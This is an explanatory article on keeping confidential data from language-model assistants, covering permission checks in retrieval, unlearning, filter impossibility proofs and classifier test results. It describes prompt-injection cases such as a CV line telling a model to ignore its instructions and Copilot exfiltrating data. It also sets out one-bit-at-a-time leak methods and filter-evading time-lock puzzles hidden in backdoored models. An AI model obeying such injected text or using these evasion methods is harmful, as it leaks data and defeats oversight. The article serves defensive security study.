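# Access control over what data a language model can see: cryptographic and information-flow approaches

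## How data reach a language model, and what access control means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Companies now let employees ask questions of models connected to email, files and databases, some of which contain confidential data. There are two kinds of safeguard, content filters and access control. A content filter is a program, often a language model, that accepts or rejects a prompt or an answer by judging its text. Access control sets rules for who may read or use which data, and a program other than the model enforces them. Engineers developed the basic ideas of access control for the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s.

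Access control for language models takes several forms. A company can check permissions before a document enters the prompt, encrypt the document and hand out keys selectively, track where data go once the model has read them, require a key to use parts of the model, or leave sensitive data out of training. Each method has drawbacks and protects against only some people. With any of them, a reader can sometimes work out a protected fact from data the reader is allowed to see.

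An imaginary company makes the differences easier to follow. Its assistant runs on a language model and can reach a staff handbook that anyone may read, a payroll file, and a plan for a merger that the company has not announced. An employee, a payroll officer and a director all use the assistant, with these permissions:

| | Handbook | Payroll file | Merger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | may read | may not | may not |
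| Payroll officer | may read | may read | may not |
| Director | may read | may not | may read |

The company does not let the director see individual salaries because she does not need them for her work, even though she outranks the payroll officer.

### The routes by which data reach a model

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. They may then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a narrower collection, such as a company's own reports. Whatever the model learns in either stage is called parametric knowledge. This knowledge is stored in the weights, so it is present in every conversation with every user.

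Everything else arrives in the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context includes the prompt, made up of the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. It may also include passages that a search program finds in a document store and places beside the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the model can call tools, such as a database, a web search or a calculator, their results go into the context too, as do messages from other models working on the same job. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations that the system adds to later ones.

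*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys these stores and finds that they leak in different ways. A database can have permissions on its rows and columns, but a spreadsheet usually has none, so a program that can open the file can read all of it. A document store can leak through its embeddings, the numerical codes the search program uses to compare texts, because an attacker can reconstruct text from them. A note that the assistant saved to memory while helping one person can resurface when it helps another.

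Suppose the payroll officer asks whether overtime costs more in one warehouse than in the other. The assistant writes a database query, reads several hundred rows of pay data, passes the figures to a calculator, saves a note for next time and answers "about 8% more". The answer is harmless, but the salaries are now in the query result, in the text sent to the calculator, and perhaps in the note. When a model only answered questions, it was enough for a company to guard the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that this single point of control is lost with an agent, which is a model that calls tools in a loop to finish a task.

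### Why a fact in the weights is hard to take back

If the board takes the director off the merger, an administrator removes her permission, and the search program stops fetching the plan for her, starting with her next question. The model cannot repeat the plan from its weights, because they never contained it. But if the assistant saved a summary of the plan to memory earlier, that summary must be deleted separately. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in the literature that yet meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory.

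If the company had fine-tuned the model on the plan, the administrator would have no file to restrict. Training spreads a document's influence over many weights, mixed with the influence of everything else. Researchers call the attempt to remove that influence machine unlearning. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Because training involves chance, it yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by a small tolerance. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

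Much published work on unlearning only trains the model to refuse or makes a particular answer less likely, as Yoon and colleagues complain. It is also often unclear what the model should forget. They ask whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

The effects of the weaker methods often do not last. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six of them to Yi-6B, an openly available model that started with 78.9% accuracy on the material to be forgotten. All six lowered that accuracy, but when the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the forgotten material, it returned to about 77% under two of the methods. This test is a worst case, since someone who already holds the secret text has little need to extract it. However, fine-tuning on unrelated text also brought knowledge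 back, more slowly. The researchers found one case of targeted forgetting that appeared irreversible, and they describe such results as exceptionally hard to get.

Even routine compression can undo unlearning. Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to a few coarse values so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a finding from a 2025 machine-learning conference that rounding to four bits per weight reversed unlearning, with recovery of up to 83%. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning shifts a typical weight by about 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have had without unlearning, and the compressed model can end up close to the original, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after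 compressing models unlearned with its method to eight and four bits, though that test did not include the fine-tuning that restored knowledge in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. A company that must be able to withdraw a fact can do so much more reliably if it keeps the fact out of the weights.

### Principals, permissions and the check outside the model

The vocabulary of access control owes much to a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which can therefore be held accountable. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. An access control list names the principals who may use an object, and revoking an authorization means taking it away. Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, must come first, because a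 list of people who may open the payroll file does not protect the file if another employee can pass for the payroll officer.

Programs can be principals too. The company may give its assistant an account that can open all three documents, or it may have the assistant use the permissions of whoever is asking. The second option better fits the rule of least privilege, which is that every user and program should hold only the permissions needed for the current job, to limit the damage an error or attack can do.

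The permissions an agent needs change with its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying that the work is finished on item 745 in a software project's issue tracker. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and it needs nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent needs different permissions. A phone app's developer can settle its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but nobody knows an agent's proper permissions until the user makes the request. How to derive them safely is an open research problem.

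A language model is poorly suited to enforcing permissions. Phil Windley, in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025), describes the usual division of labour. A policy decision point checks a request against the rules and permits or denies it, and a policy enforcement point then limits what the application can fetch. When the employee asks what her manager earns, the decision point finds no permission for the payroll file, and the enforcement point keeps the file out of the search. The application assembles a prompt only after these steps. An instruction in the prompt such as "do not reveal confidential information" comes too late, because the model can already see the confidential information and the instruction is only guidance.

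Christodorescu and colleagues make the same objection in terms of probability. A model that correctly refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can deliberately search for those failures. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, and nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly. A conventional check can contain bugs, but engineers can inspect it, and it gives the same result whenever the rules and the request are the same.

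### Confidentiality, integrity and prompt injection

So far the concern has been confidentiality, meaning who may learn a piece of data. Integrity concerns who may have written or altered the data, and therefore how far anyone should trust it. The two vary independently. The handbook isn't confidential, but its integrity matters, because if any visitor could edit the page on expenses, the assistant would pass on the visitor's version as company policy.

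Low-integrity text is unusually dangerous when a language model reads it, because the model may follow instructions hidden in the text as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate who has no direct access to the system hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may obey.

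The title compares this attack with an older one, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, so it processes the CV and the recruiter's instructions in the same way. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges for them, and to limit those privileges by conventional means. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

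An attack on integrity can lead to a breach of confidentiality. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the hidden prompt, searched for sensitive information, and put it in an innocent-looking link that sent it to the attacker when the user clicked. The user was allowed to read that information, so a check on read permissions alone would not have stopped the theft. Memory can make such an attack permanent. A different injection wrote instructions into the memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac, and the app kept sending the user's conversations to an attacker's server. Defences against this kind of theft label data by confidentiality and integrity and restrict where the labelled data may go.

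### Three different aims

Protecting data from AI can mean keeping the data from the model, from a user who queries the model, or from the company that runs the model. A measure that achieves one of these may do nothing for the others.

The payroll file is an example of data that must be kept from some users. The model has to read the file to help the payroll officer, but it must not have the file in its context when the employee asks. This works only as well as the permissions behind it. Microsoft says that Copilot reads only what the user may already view, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* describes how old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups let employees view more than anyone intended. Few people found such files when they had to look by hand, but an assistant searches all of them in seconds. Michael Bargury of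 the security firm Zenity told *Fortune* that he had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees. He thinks companies cannot solve the problem by closing off files one at a time and should concentrate on detecting misuse. His firm works in misuse detection, and companies can restrict files and detect misuse at the same time.

The board might also decide that no AI system should process the merger plan, even for the director, who may read it herself. A fault in Copilot shows how this restriction can fail separately from limits on what users may read. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot summarized messages in users' Drafts and Sent folders despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they could not already see. That may well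 be right, but the customers had set the labels to keep the messages away from Copilot itself.

If the assistant runs on a provider's servers, the provider's staff, or an intruder there, may also be able to read the payroll file while the model processes it. Permission checks give little protection against a provider that operates them. The remedies are encryption and enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can prove which program they run before they receive a decryption key. But an assistant inside an enclave will still tell the employee a manager's salary if the application has put the payroll file in the assistant's context.

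### Judging a text and checking a permission

A content filter works on the meaning of a text, while an access check uses who is asking and where the data came from, so it doesn't need to understand the text. For example, "The warehouse manager earns 61,000 a year" is a correct answer when a payroll officer asks, but a leak when it is shown to an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries. A filter that sees only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ only in who reads it.

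The employee can also ask for the salary in Portuguese, as a riddle, or one digit at a time, and a filter has to recognize each version. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden content because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. If the application never fetched the payroll file, though, rewording the request does not change what the model can quote from it.

The access check has its own weakness, which also comes from ignoring meaning. If someone in the personnel department pastes a paragraph of the merger plan into the handbook, the check will release it to every employee, because the handbook is open to all. A filter might detect that the paragraph does not belong there. The check also won't prevent the employee from asking the assistant for next month's room bookings, the visitor list and the new travel rules, all of which she may read, and concluding from them that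 a merger is coming.

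## Why content filters cannot give a general guarantee

A content filter has to recognize a forbidden fact in whatever form it appears. Computer scientists have published several proofs that, under certain assumptions, no filter can do this in every case. Some of those assumptions don't hold for the filters companies now run, and the best of those filters do well in tests.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function f. The model's provider chooses a set P of permitted texts. If a text x is in P, then f(x) = x and the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, f replaces x with a permitted text such as "I am unable to answer". A syntactic rule defines P by the characters in a text, for example by banning the word "merger". A semantic rule defines P by meaning, for example by banning any text that reveals a merger. Most filters built on language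 models apply semantic rules, because the user and the assistant can evade a ban on the word "merger" by calling the merger "the wedding".

### Predicting what a program will do

Users can give a language model a program to run, or step-by-step instructions that amount to one. The employee might paste in twenty lines of code and ask the assistant to run them on the files it can open and show her the result. Whether the answer reveals the merger then depends on what the code does.

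Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the date of the merger. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q without showing its output and then prints the date. The new program prints the date if and only if Q eventually stops, so the checker would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

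Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter on prompts or answers can reliably detect every program whose behaviour the provider has forbidden. They add that this conclusion does not strictly apply to real computers. It relies on Rice's theorem, which is about idealized machines with unlimited memory. On a machine with limited memory, a checker can in principle run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. That may take far too long to be useful, and they cite the difficulty of detecting computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. However, a filter can avoid the general problem by refusing any code it cannot analyse, although it will then refuse some harmless code.

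### Permitting everything or nothing

The central theorem in *LLM Censorship* covers texts of limited length, so it does not depend on unlimited memory. It concerns a filter that examines only the model's answer, and it assumes that the model can follow an instruction to encode its answer before giving it. It also assumes what Glukhov and colleagues call invariance, which means that if the filter must block a text x, it must also block any encoded version g(x) that the user knows how to decode. Invariance is required because a reader who can decode a message learns as much from it as from the original. The code g must be invertible, meaning that every encoded text decodes to exactly one original.

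Suppose the filter must block "The merger closes in May" but may pass "The canteen closes in May". Let g be a code that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. If the employee has told the assistant to use this code, she can learn when the merger closes from the canteen sentence. The filter receives only the answer, which does not show whether she has the code. Under invariance, it must therefore block the canteen sentence too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, because some code swaps it with a forbidden one. So if the filter must block one text, it must block all of them. In symbols, P must be either ∅ or Σⁿ, the set of all texts up to n tokens long.

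Invariance is a very demanding requirement. Two people can agree that any sentence stands for any other, which makes every sentence suspect. A company would normally be satisfied with a filter that makes leaks rare, and the theorem does not rule that out. The employee also could not have written this particular code without already knowing the sentence about the merger. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general method, such as encryption, that works on text the attacker has never seen. But ordinary encryption produces gibberish, which a filter can block.

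The premise that models can encode their own answers was doubtful in 2023, when models often made arithmetic mistakes. It is more plausible now that many models can run code and use a program to do the encoding.

A filter can also avoid the theorem's limit by examining the prompt along with the answer, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The employee has to tell the assistant about the code somewhere, so a filter that has processed her instruction need not treat every canteen notice as a possible secret. But the filter still has to work out what a complicated instruction will do, which raises the problem of predicting programs again.

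A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by restricting the model's outputs, but this removes most of the model's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only a short list of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", which the provider can check one by one. If the provider also restricts the questions to a list, it can check every pair of question and answer in advance, though a lookup table would then work as well as a language model.

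### Building a secret from permitted answers

Even a filter that judges each answer correctly can let a secret through in pieces. Suppose the company wants to hide that it will buy a haulage firm called Alder in May. In three separate conversations, the employee asks which haulage firm's accounts the lawyers are reviewing, what the finance department has to finish by May, and how the company usually announces a purchase. Each answer may be harmless by itself, and a filter that handles one conversation at a time never has all three. Glukhov and colleagues write the general case as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where w is the forbidden text, the e's are permitted pieces, and S is the way they fit together.

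The argument is limited because it requires the employee to know S. The assistant may print any letter of the alphabet, and every secret consists of letters, but anyone who could put the letters in the right order would already know the secret. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the danger must be assessed case by case. It is greatest when the person asking already suspects most of the truth and needs a few details.

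They also describe an extreme case that needs no such knowledge, in which the filter passes only the answers "Yes" and "No". Computers store each letter as eight bits, each a one or a zero. The employee asks the assistant to convert the name of the company in the merger plan into bits and to answer "Yes" if the first bit is a one. In a new conversation she asks about the second bit, and so on. The five letters of "Alder" take 40 questions. If she has a list of 32 candidates, she needs only five questions, because each well-chosen question halves the list. The method works with any two permitted answers, however innocent, once she and the assistant agree which of them stands for a one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter on answers can exclude this kind of leak only if it permits a single answer to everything.

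This argument assumes that the model converts text accurately and that nothing blocks the questions. A filter on prompts might well notice someone asking for the bits of a confidential document. Because each answer carries at most one bit, the company can also limit the leak by limiting the number of questions. The assistant must also have access to the merger plan. If the plan is not in its context or its weights, the assistant can only guess, and its forty answers are useless to the employee.

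### Time-lock puzzles

The all-or-nothing theorem does not apply to a filter that examines prompts and answers together, but such a filter usually has less computing power than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* on this difference. They expect filters to be weaker because a company could use an equally powerful filter in place of the model, and would also have to ensure that the filter was itself trustworthy.

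The argument's main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message to the future. Anyone can open the puzzle, but only after a set amount of computing. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, then chooses a number of steps t and a starting number r, which should share no factor with n. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. A solver who knows only n, r and t has to square r, take the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this on each result until it has been done t times. Extra computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

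The maker of the puzzle knows p and q, so she can take a shortcut and replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4, or 16. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small, but it saves nearly all the work when the primes are hundreds of digits long and there are millions of steps. Cryptographers have looked for decades for a shortcut that solvers could use, but nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer would provide one for this version of the puzzle.

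The maker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a message. If she sets t so that the model has time to finish the squaring but the filter does not, only the model can read the message.

A cautious filter might reject anything that resembles a puzzle, so Ball and colleagues disguise the puzzle. A language model uses random numbers to choose among the likely next tokens when it writes text. They take a program that writes innocent prompts and replace its random numbers with the digits of the encrypted puzzle. The program then produces an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a question about travel expenses. A model that has the same program can recover the digits from the tokens, solve the puzzle and obtain the hidden message. A fast filter cannot distinguish the digits from random ones, so it has to accept both this prompt and a real question about expenses, or reject both.

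### What each theorem assumes

Ball and colleagues prove four main theorems about filters that accept or reject. Three concern filters on prompts and differ in how much the hostile user and the model have in common. In the table, an efficient filter is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

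| Theorem | What the filter examines | What the hostile user relies on | Cryptographic assumption | Filters it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | A model that solves hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles are secure | Those much faster than the model |
| 2 | Prompt | A secret key shared with the model | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
| 3 | Prompt | The model's public key, which the filter also has | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
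| 4 | Prompt and answer | Nothing; the model itself produces the harm | Time-lock puzzles are secure | All efficient filters, even slower than the model |

Theorem 1 is the most important because the user and the model need no key. In this theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if its running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle of a million squarings would be safe only from filters limited to roughly a thousand steps. A filter that needs a third as much computation as the model could fall outside the theorem. Theorems 2 and 3 cover such filters too and rest on weaker or more familiar cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model set up to help the attacker, such as one in which somebody has planted a key.

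In Theorem 4, which is about harmful answers, Ball and colleagues represent harm by a function that gives each answer a score, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. They construct a model whose answers contain hidden puzzles, and a scoring function that solves the puzzles and scores the answers by what the puzzles contain. No efficient filter can tell these answers from harmless ones. This holds even though the filter receives the prompt as well as the answer, a case that the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does not cover.

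The lack of a general guarantee matters more when harm is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It is much easier to recognize the harm in a sentence that names the merger partner.

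Another theorem covers filters that may reword a prompt instead of rejecting it. It shows that a hidden message can survive the rewording if text can be watermarked, or invisibly marked, in a way that survives the same rewording.

### Some models and all models

The theorems prove that unfilterable models exist, but not that any model now in use is one of them. For Theorem 1, Ball and colleagues take an arbitrary model and modify it so that it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and obeys the message inside. They call this behaviour contrived, and no developer would choose to build it in. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the results to any filter-based system and any future technology, which is more than the proofs support.

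Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in Ethereum contracts as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than 60 million dollars in 2016. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to acquire the behaviour in the proof.

The result matters most to a company that uses a model it has no reason to trust. The modified model behaves exactly like the original on almost all ordinary prompts, so the company could test it at length from the outside, find nothing wrong, and train a filter that misses every hostile prompt.

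Ball and colleagues conclude from this that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They argue that safety requires access to the model's architecture and weights, so a filter that can only send the model prompts and collect its answers is not enough. They direct this argument against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own to check the actions of more powerful agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI must be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

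The conclusion is broader than the theorems, which show that one arrangement fails for some models but do not prove that a model with judgment built in would do better. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also fail, and Ball and colleagues cite research on how shallow such training can be.

A later proof reaches a similar result by a different route. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes work that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published in May 2026. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that there are limits to what any finite set of rules can prove. Vassilev adapts Gödel's reasoning to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. His proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works, and he thinks companies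 can make the search too expensive for most attackers. Companies would have to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to recover quickly from the ones they miss.

### How well deployed filters work

Researchers reported several bypasses of commercial filters in 2025 and 2026. But a filter that someone can bypass may still stop nearly everyone, and how often it fails has to be measured.

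Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures for filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier examined the user's prompt and another examined the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of permitted and prohibited subjects. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest to break it, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a filter on many different queries.

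*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which replaces the two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the prompt. This classifier caught more attacks but took 50% more computation, so the system first runs a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one openly available model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe gives a suspicious score, the system also runs the separate classifier and combines the two scores.

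Paid testers attacked each design with eight test questions. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single method drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
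| One filter for both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last design would add a little under 1% to the cost of running a model if the first still added 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the last design's refusals on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged one query in 2,000. That figure includes any queries that deserved refusal, so the rate of false refusals cannot be higher.

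The attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the last design. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is a strong result, but it rests on few events. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities, so the difference could be partly luck. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design that combines a small filter with a larger one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. All the researchers work for the company that sells the product, although the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security also tested versions of it.

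A low rate of false refusals on one model does not carry over to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters more strictly because the model was unusually good at hacking. When the filters flagged a query, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though it no longer did so a few days later. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but an immunologist set off the filters with standard cancer-medicine terms. A session can contain many queries, so the 5% is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Still, the episode shows how many false refusals a company may have to accept if it wants its filters to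 miss very few harmful requests.

Some of the theorems also do not cover the newer design. The all-or-nothing theorem does not apply because the design judges prompt and answer together. Its probe uses the model's internal computations, which Ball and colleagues assume a filter cannot use. If a model did solve a hidden puzzle, the message would have to pass through those computations, where a probe might detect it. However, Glukhov and colleagues warn that reliable detection from a model's internals would be hard to guarantee, and Cunningham and colleagues offer test results, not a proof.

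These figures are encouraging for the company with the merger plan, but they don't directly apply to its case. Information about nerve gas is off limits to every user, and Anthropic could train its classifiers on very many examples. The merger plan is off limits to the employee but open to the director, so the filter would need the identity of the person asking. It would also need access to the plan's contents to detect them in an answer, which means giving the plan to one more program.

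### A check that does not depend on meaning

Rice's theorem does not limit a permission check, because the check does not have to predict what the assistant will do with the employee's instructions. Hiding those instructions in a time-lock puzzle does not help her either. If the application never fetched the merger plan, the assistant cannot reveal it, even if it reads and obeys her hidden message.

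Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. They sketch a system in which every user, model, tool and file has a security level. A tool carries out instructions only from a user or model at its own level or above, so text from an untrusted source cannot trigger a powerful tool. They admit that these rules are too restrictive to be practical alone, because useful work often requires information to pass between levels. Filters can help control these transfers, and Glukhov and colleagues favour approved templates for this purpose because a provider can check every template before anyone uses it.

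Two of the arguments against content filters also apply to access control. Permitted documents can together reveal a secret, just as permitted answers can. An assistant that is allowed to read a merger plan can still leak it one bit at a time. To prevent the second kind of leak, a company has to control where the answers go as well as what the assistant reads.

Permission checks also cannot withhold knowledge that is in the model's weights. A model that learned chemistry from its training text can answer a question about nerve gas without access to any document. Anthropic's classifiers deal with this situation, in which the provider can only judge what the model is about to write.

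## Checking permissions before data enter the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, a company can check permissions before the application searches the document store, after the search, or after the model has written its answer. The choice determines what the model reads and what can leak, and affects how useful the answers are.

### A request, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each document into passages and computes an embedding, also called a vector, for each one, as Mu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Under access control, the program also copies each document's permissions onto all of its passages, so page 7 of the merger plan carries the same restrictions as page 1.

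Suppose the employee now asks, "Is anything changing for the drivers?" The application takes five steps:

1. It identifies her. The company's login system confirms who she is and which groups she belongs to.
2. It turns her rights into a search condition, such as "the permitted readers include all staff, warehouse staff or this employee". The condition comes from the login and the company's policy, so nothing she types can change it.
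3. It converts her question into a vector and looks for the most similar passages among those that meet the condition.
4. It puts the best few passages in the context, together with her question and the developer's instructions.
5. The model writes an answer from that context.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the permitted results as a set:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

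Here D is the document store, q the question, u the user, θ the lowest acceptable relevance and P the access policy. An ordinary search program applies only the relevance condition. Relevance does not depend on permission, so the passage that best answers a question may well be one the user must not see.

Arceo and Narsing tested this with 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. When members of one department asked about another's documents, an unchecked search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98% to 100% of the questions, while a search with the permission check returned none. They also tried 90 hostile prompts, some of which claimed a false identity or told the system to ignore its rules. The unchecked search returned forbidden passages for 62% to 80% of these prompts, and the checked search again returned none. The check added about 19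 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the login, while the model took several seconds to answer.

The design predicts a result of zero, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Both researchers work for Red Hat and tested an open-source system that they help to promote. Their guarantee assumes that the login system identifies people correctly, that every document has the right owner recorded, and that nobody has taken over the server. It also requires the check to run on the company's server, because an employee could alter an app on her laptop to skip it. Running everything on the server made answers about three seconds slower in the test.

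### Before the search, after the search, after the answer

Suppose the question about the drivers produces the following similarity scores, and the application uses the best three passages.

| Passage | Similarity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger plan: Alder's lorries | 0.91 | Director |
| Merger plan: depots to close | 0.88 | Director |
| Payroll file: drivers' pay | 0.79 | Payroll officer |
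| Handbook: drivers' hours | 0.74 | Everyone |
| Handbook: who manages the drivers | 0.70 | Everyone |

If the application checks permissions before the search, the model receives the two handbook passages. If it checks after the search, it fetches the top three passages and then has to discard them all, so the assistant tells the employee that it found nothing, even though the handbook passages were relevant. If the company instead filters the answer, the model reads all three restricted passages, and the filter has to remove whatever the employee should not learn.

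An application that checks permissions after the search can fetch extra passages to make up for those it discards. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many as the application needed. It leaked no forbidden text at any store size, but the share of passages it found, out of those it should have found, fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. This happened because other departments' passages took nearly all the places in the search results.

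The loss depends on how many forbidden passages compete for those places. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports experiments on the notes that an assistant stores about its users. Checking after a search that fetched 20 notes worked exactly as well as checking first, because each test contained only eight distracting notes. Checking afterwards would lose much more in a large company's document store, where many more forbidden passages can compete. In the same experiments, an unchecked search put forbidden notes into 82% of 100,000 contexts, while checking first put none into 200,000. Checking first also retrieved more of the notes that the user was entitled to, presumably because forbidden ones no longer crowded them out.

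A late check can leak information even when it removes every forbidden passage. If the assistant reports "three results hidden", the employee learns that somebody has written about changes for the drivers. She can then ask about depots, lorries and Alder in turn and see which questions produce hidden results.

Checking permissions only after the model has answered is riskier still. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a guard that deleted any short sequence of text matching a protected document. The guard eliminated long verbatim quotations, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. After one question the figure was 3.3%, so a single-question test would have made the guard look effective. The guard compared only wording. A filter that judged meaning might have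 caught more, though it would still have the limits of any content filter.

| When the check runs | What the model reads | What can still reach the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Two handbook passages | Secrets that someone has copied into the handbook |
| After the search | Permitted passages, if any are left | Signs that hidden passages exist |
| After the answer | The merger plan and the payroll file | Reworded facts, and answers to narrow follow-up questions |

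### Letting the database enforce the rule

In many applications, the programmer has to add the permission condition to every search, and forgetting it once exposes the whole store. Row-level security moves this job to the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, for example that users may see only rows belonging to their own department. The database then applies the rule to every query, whichever program sends it.

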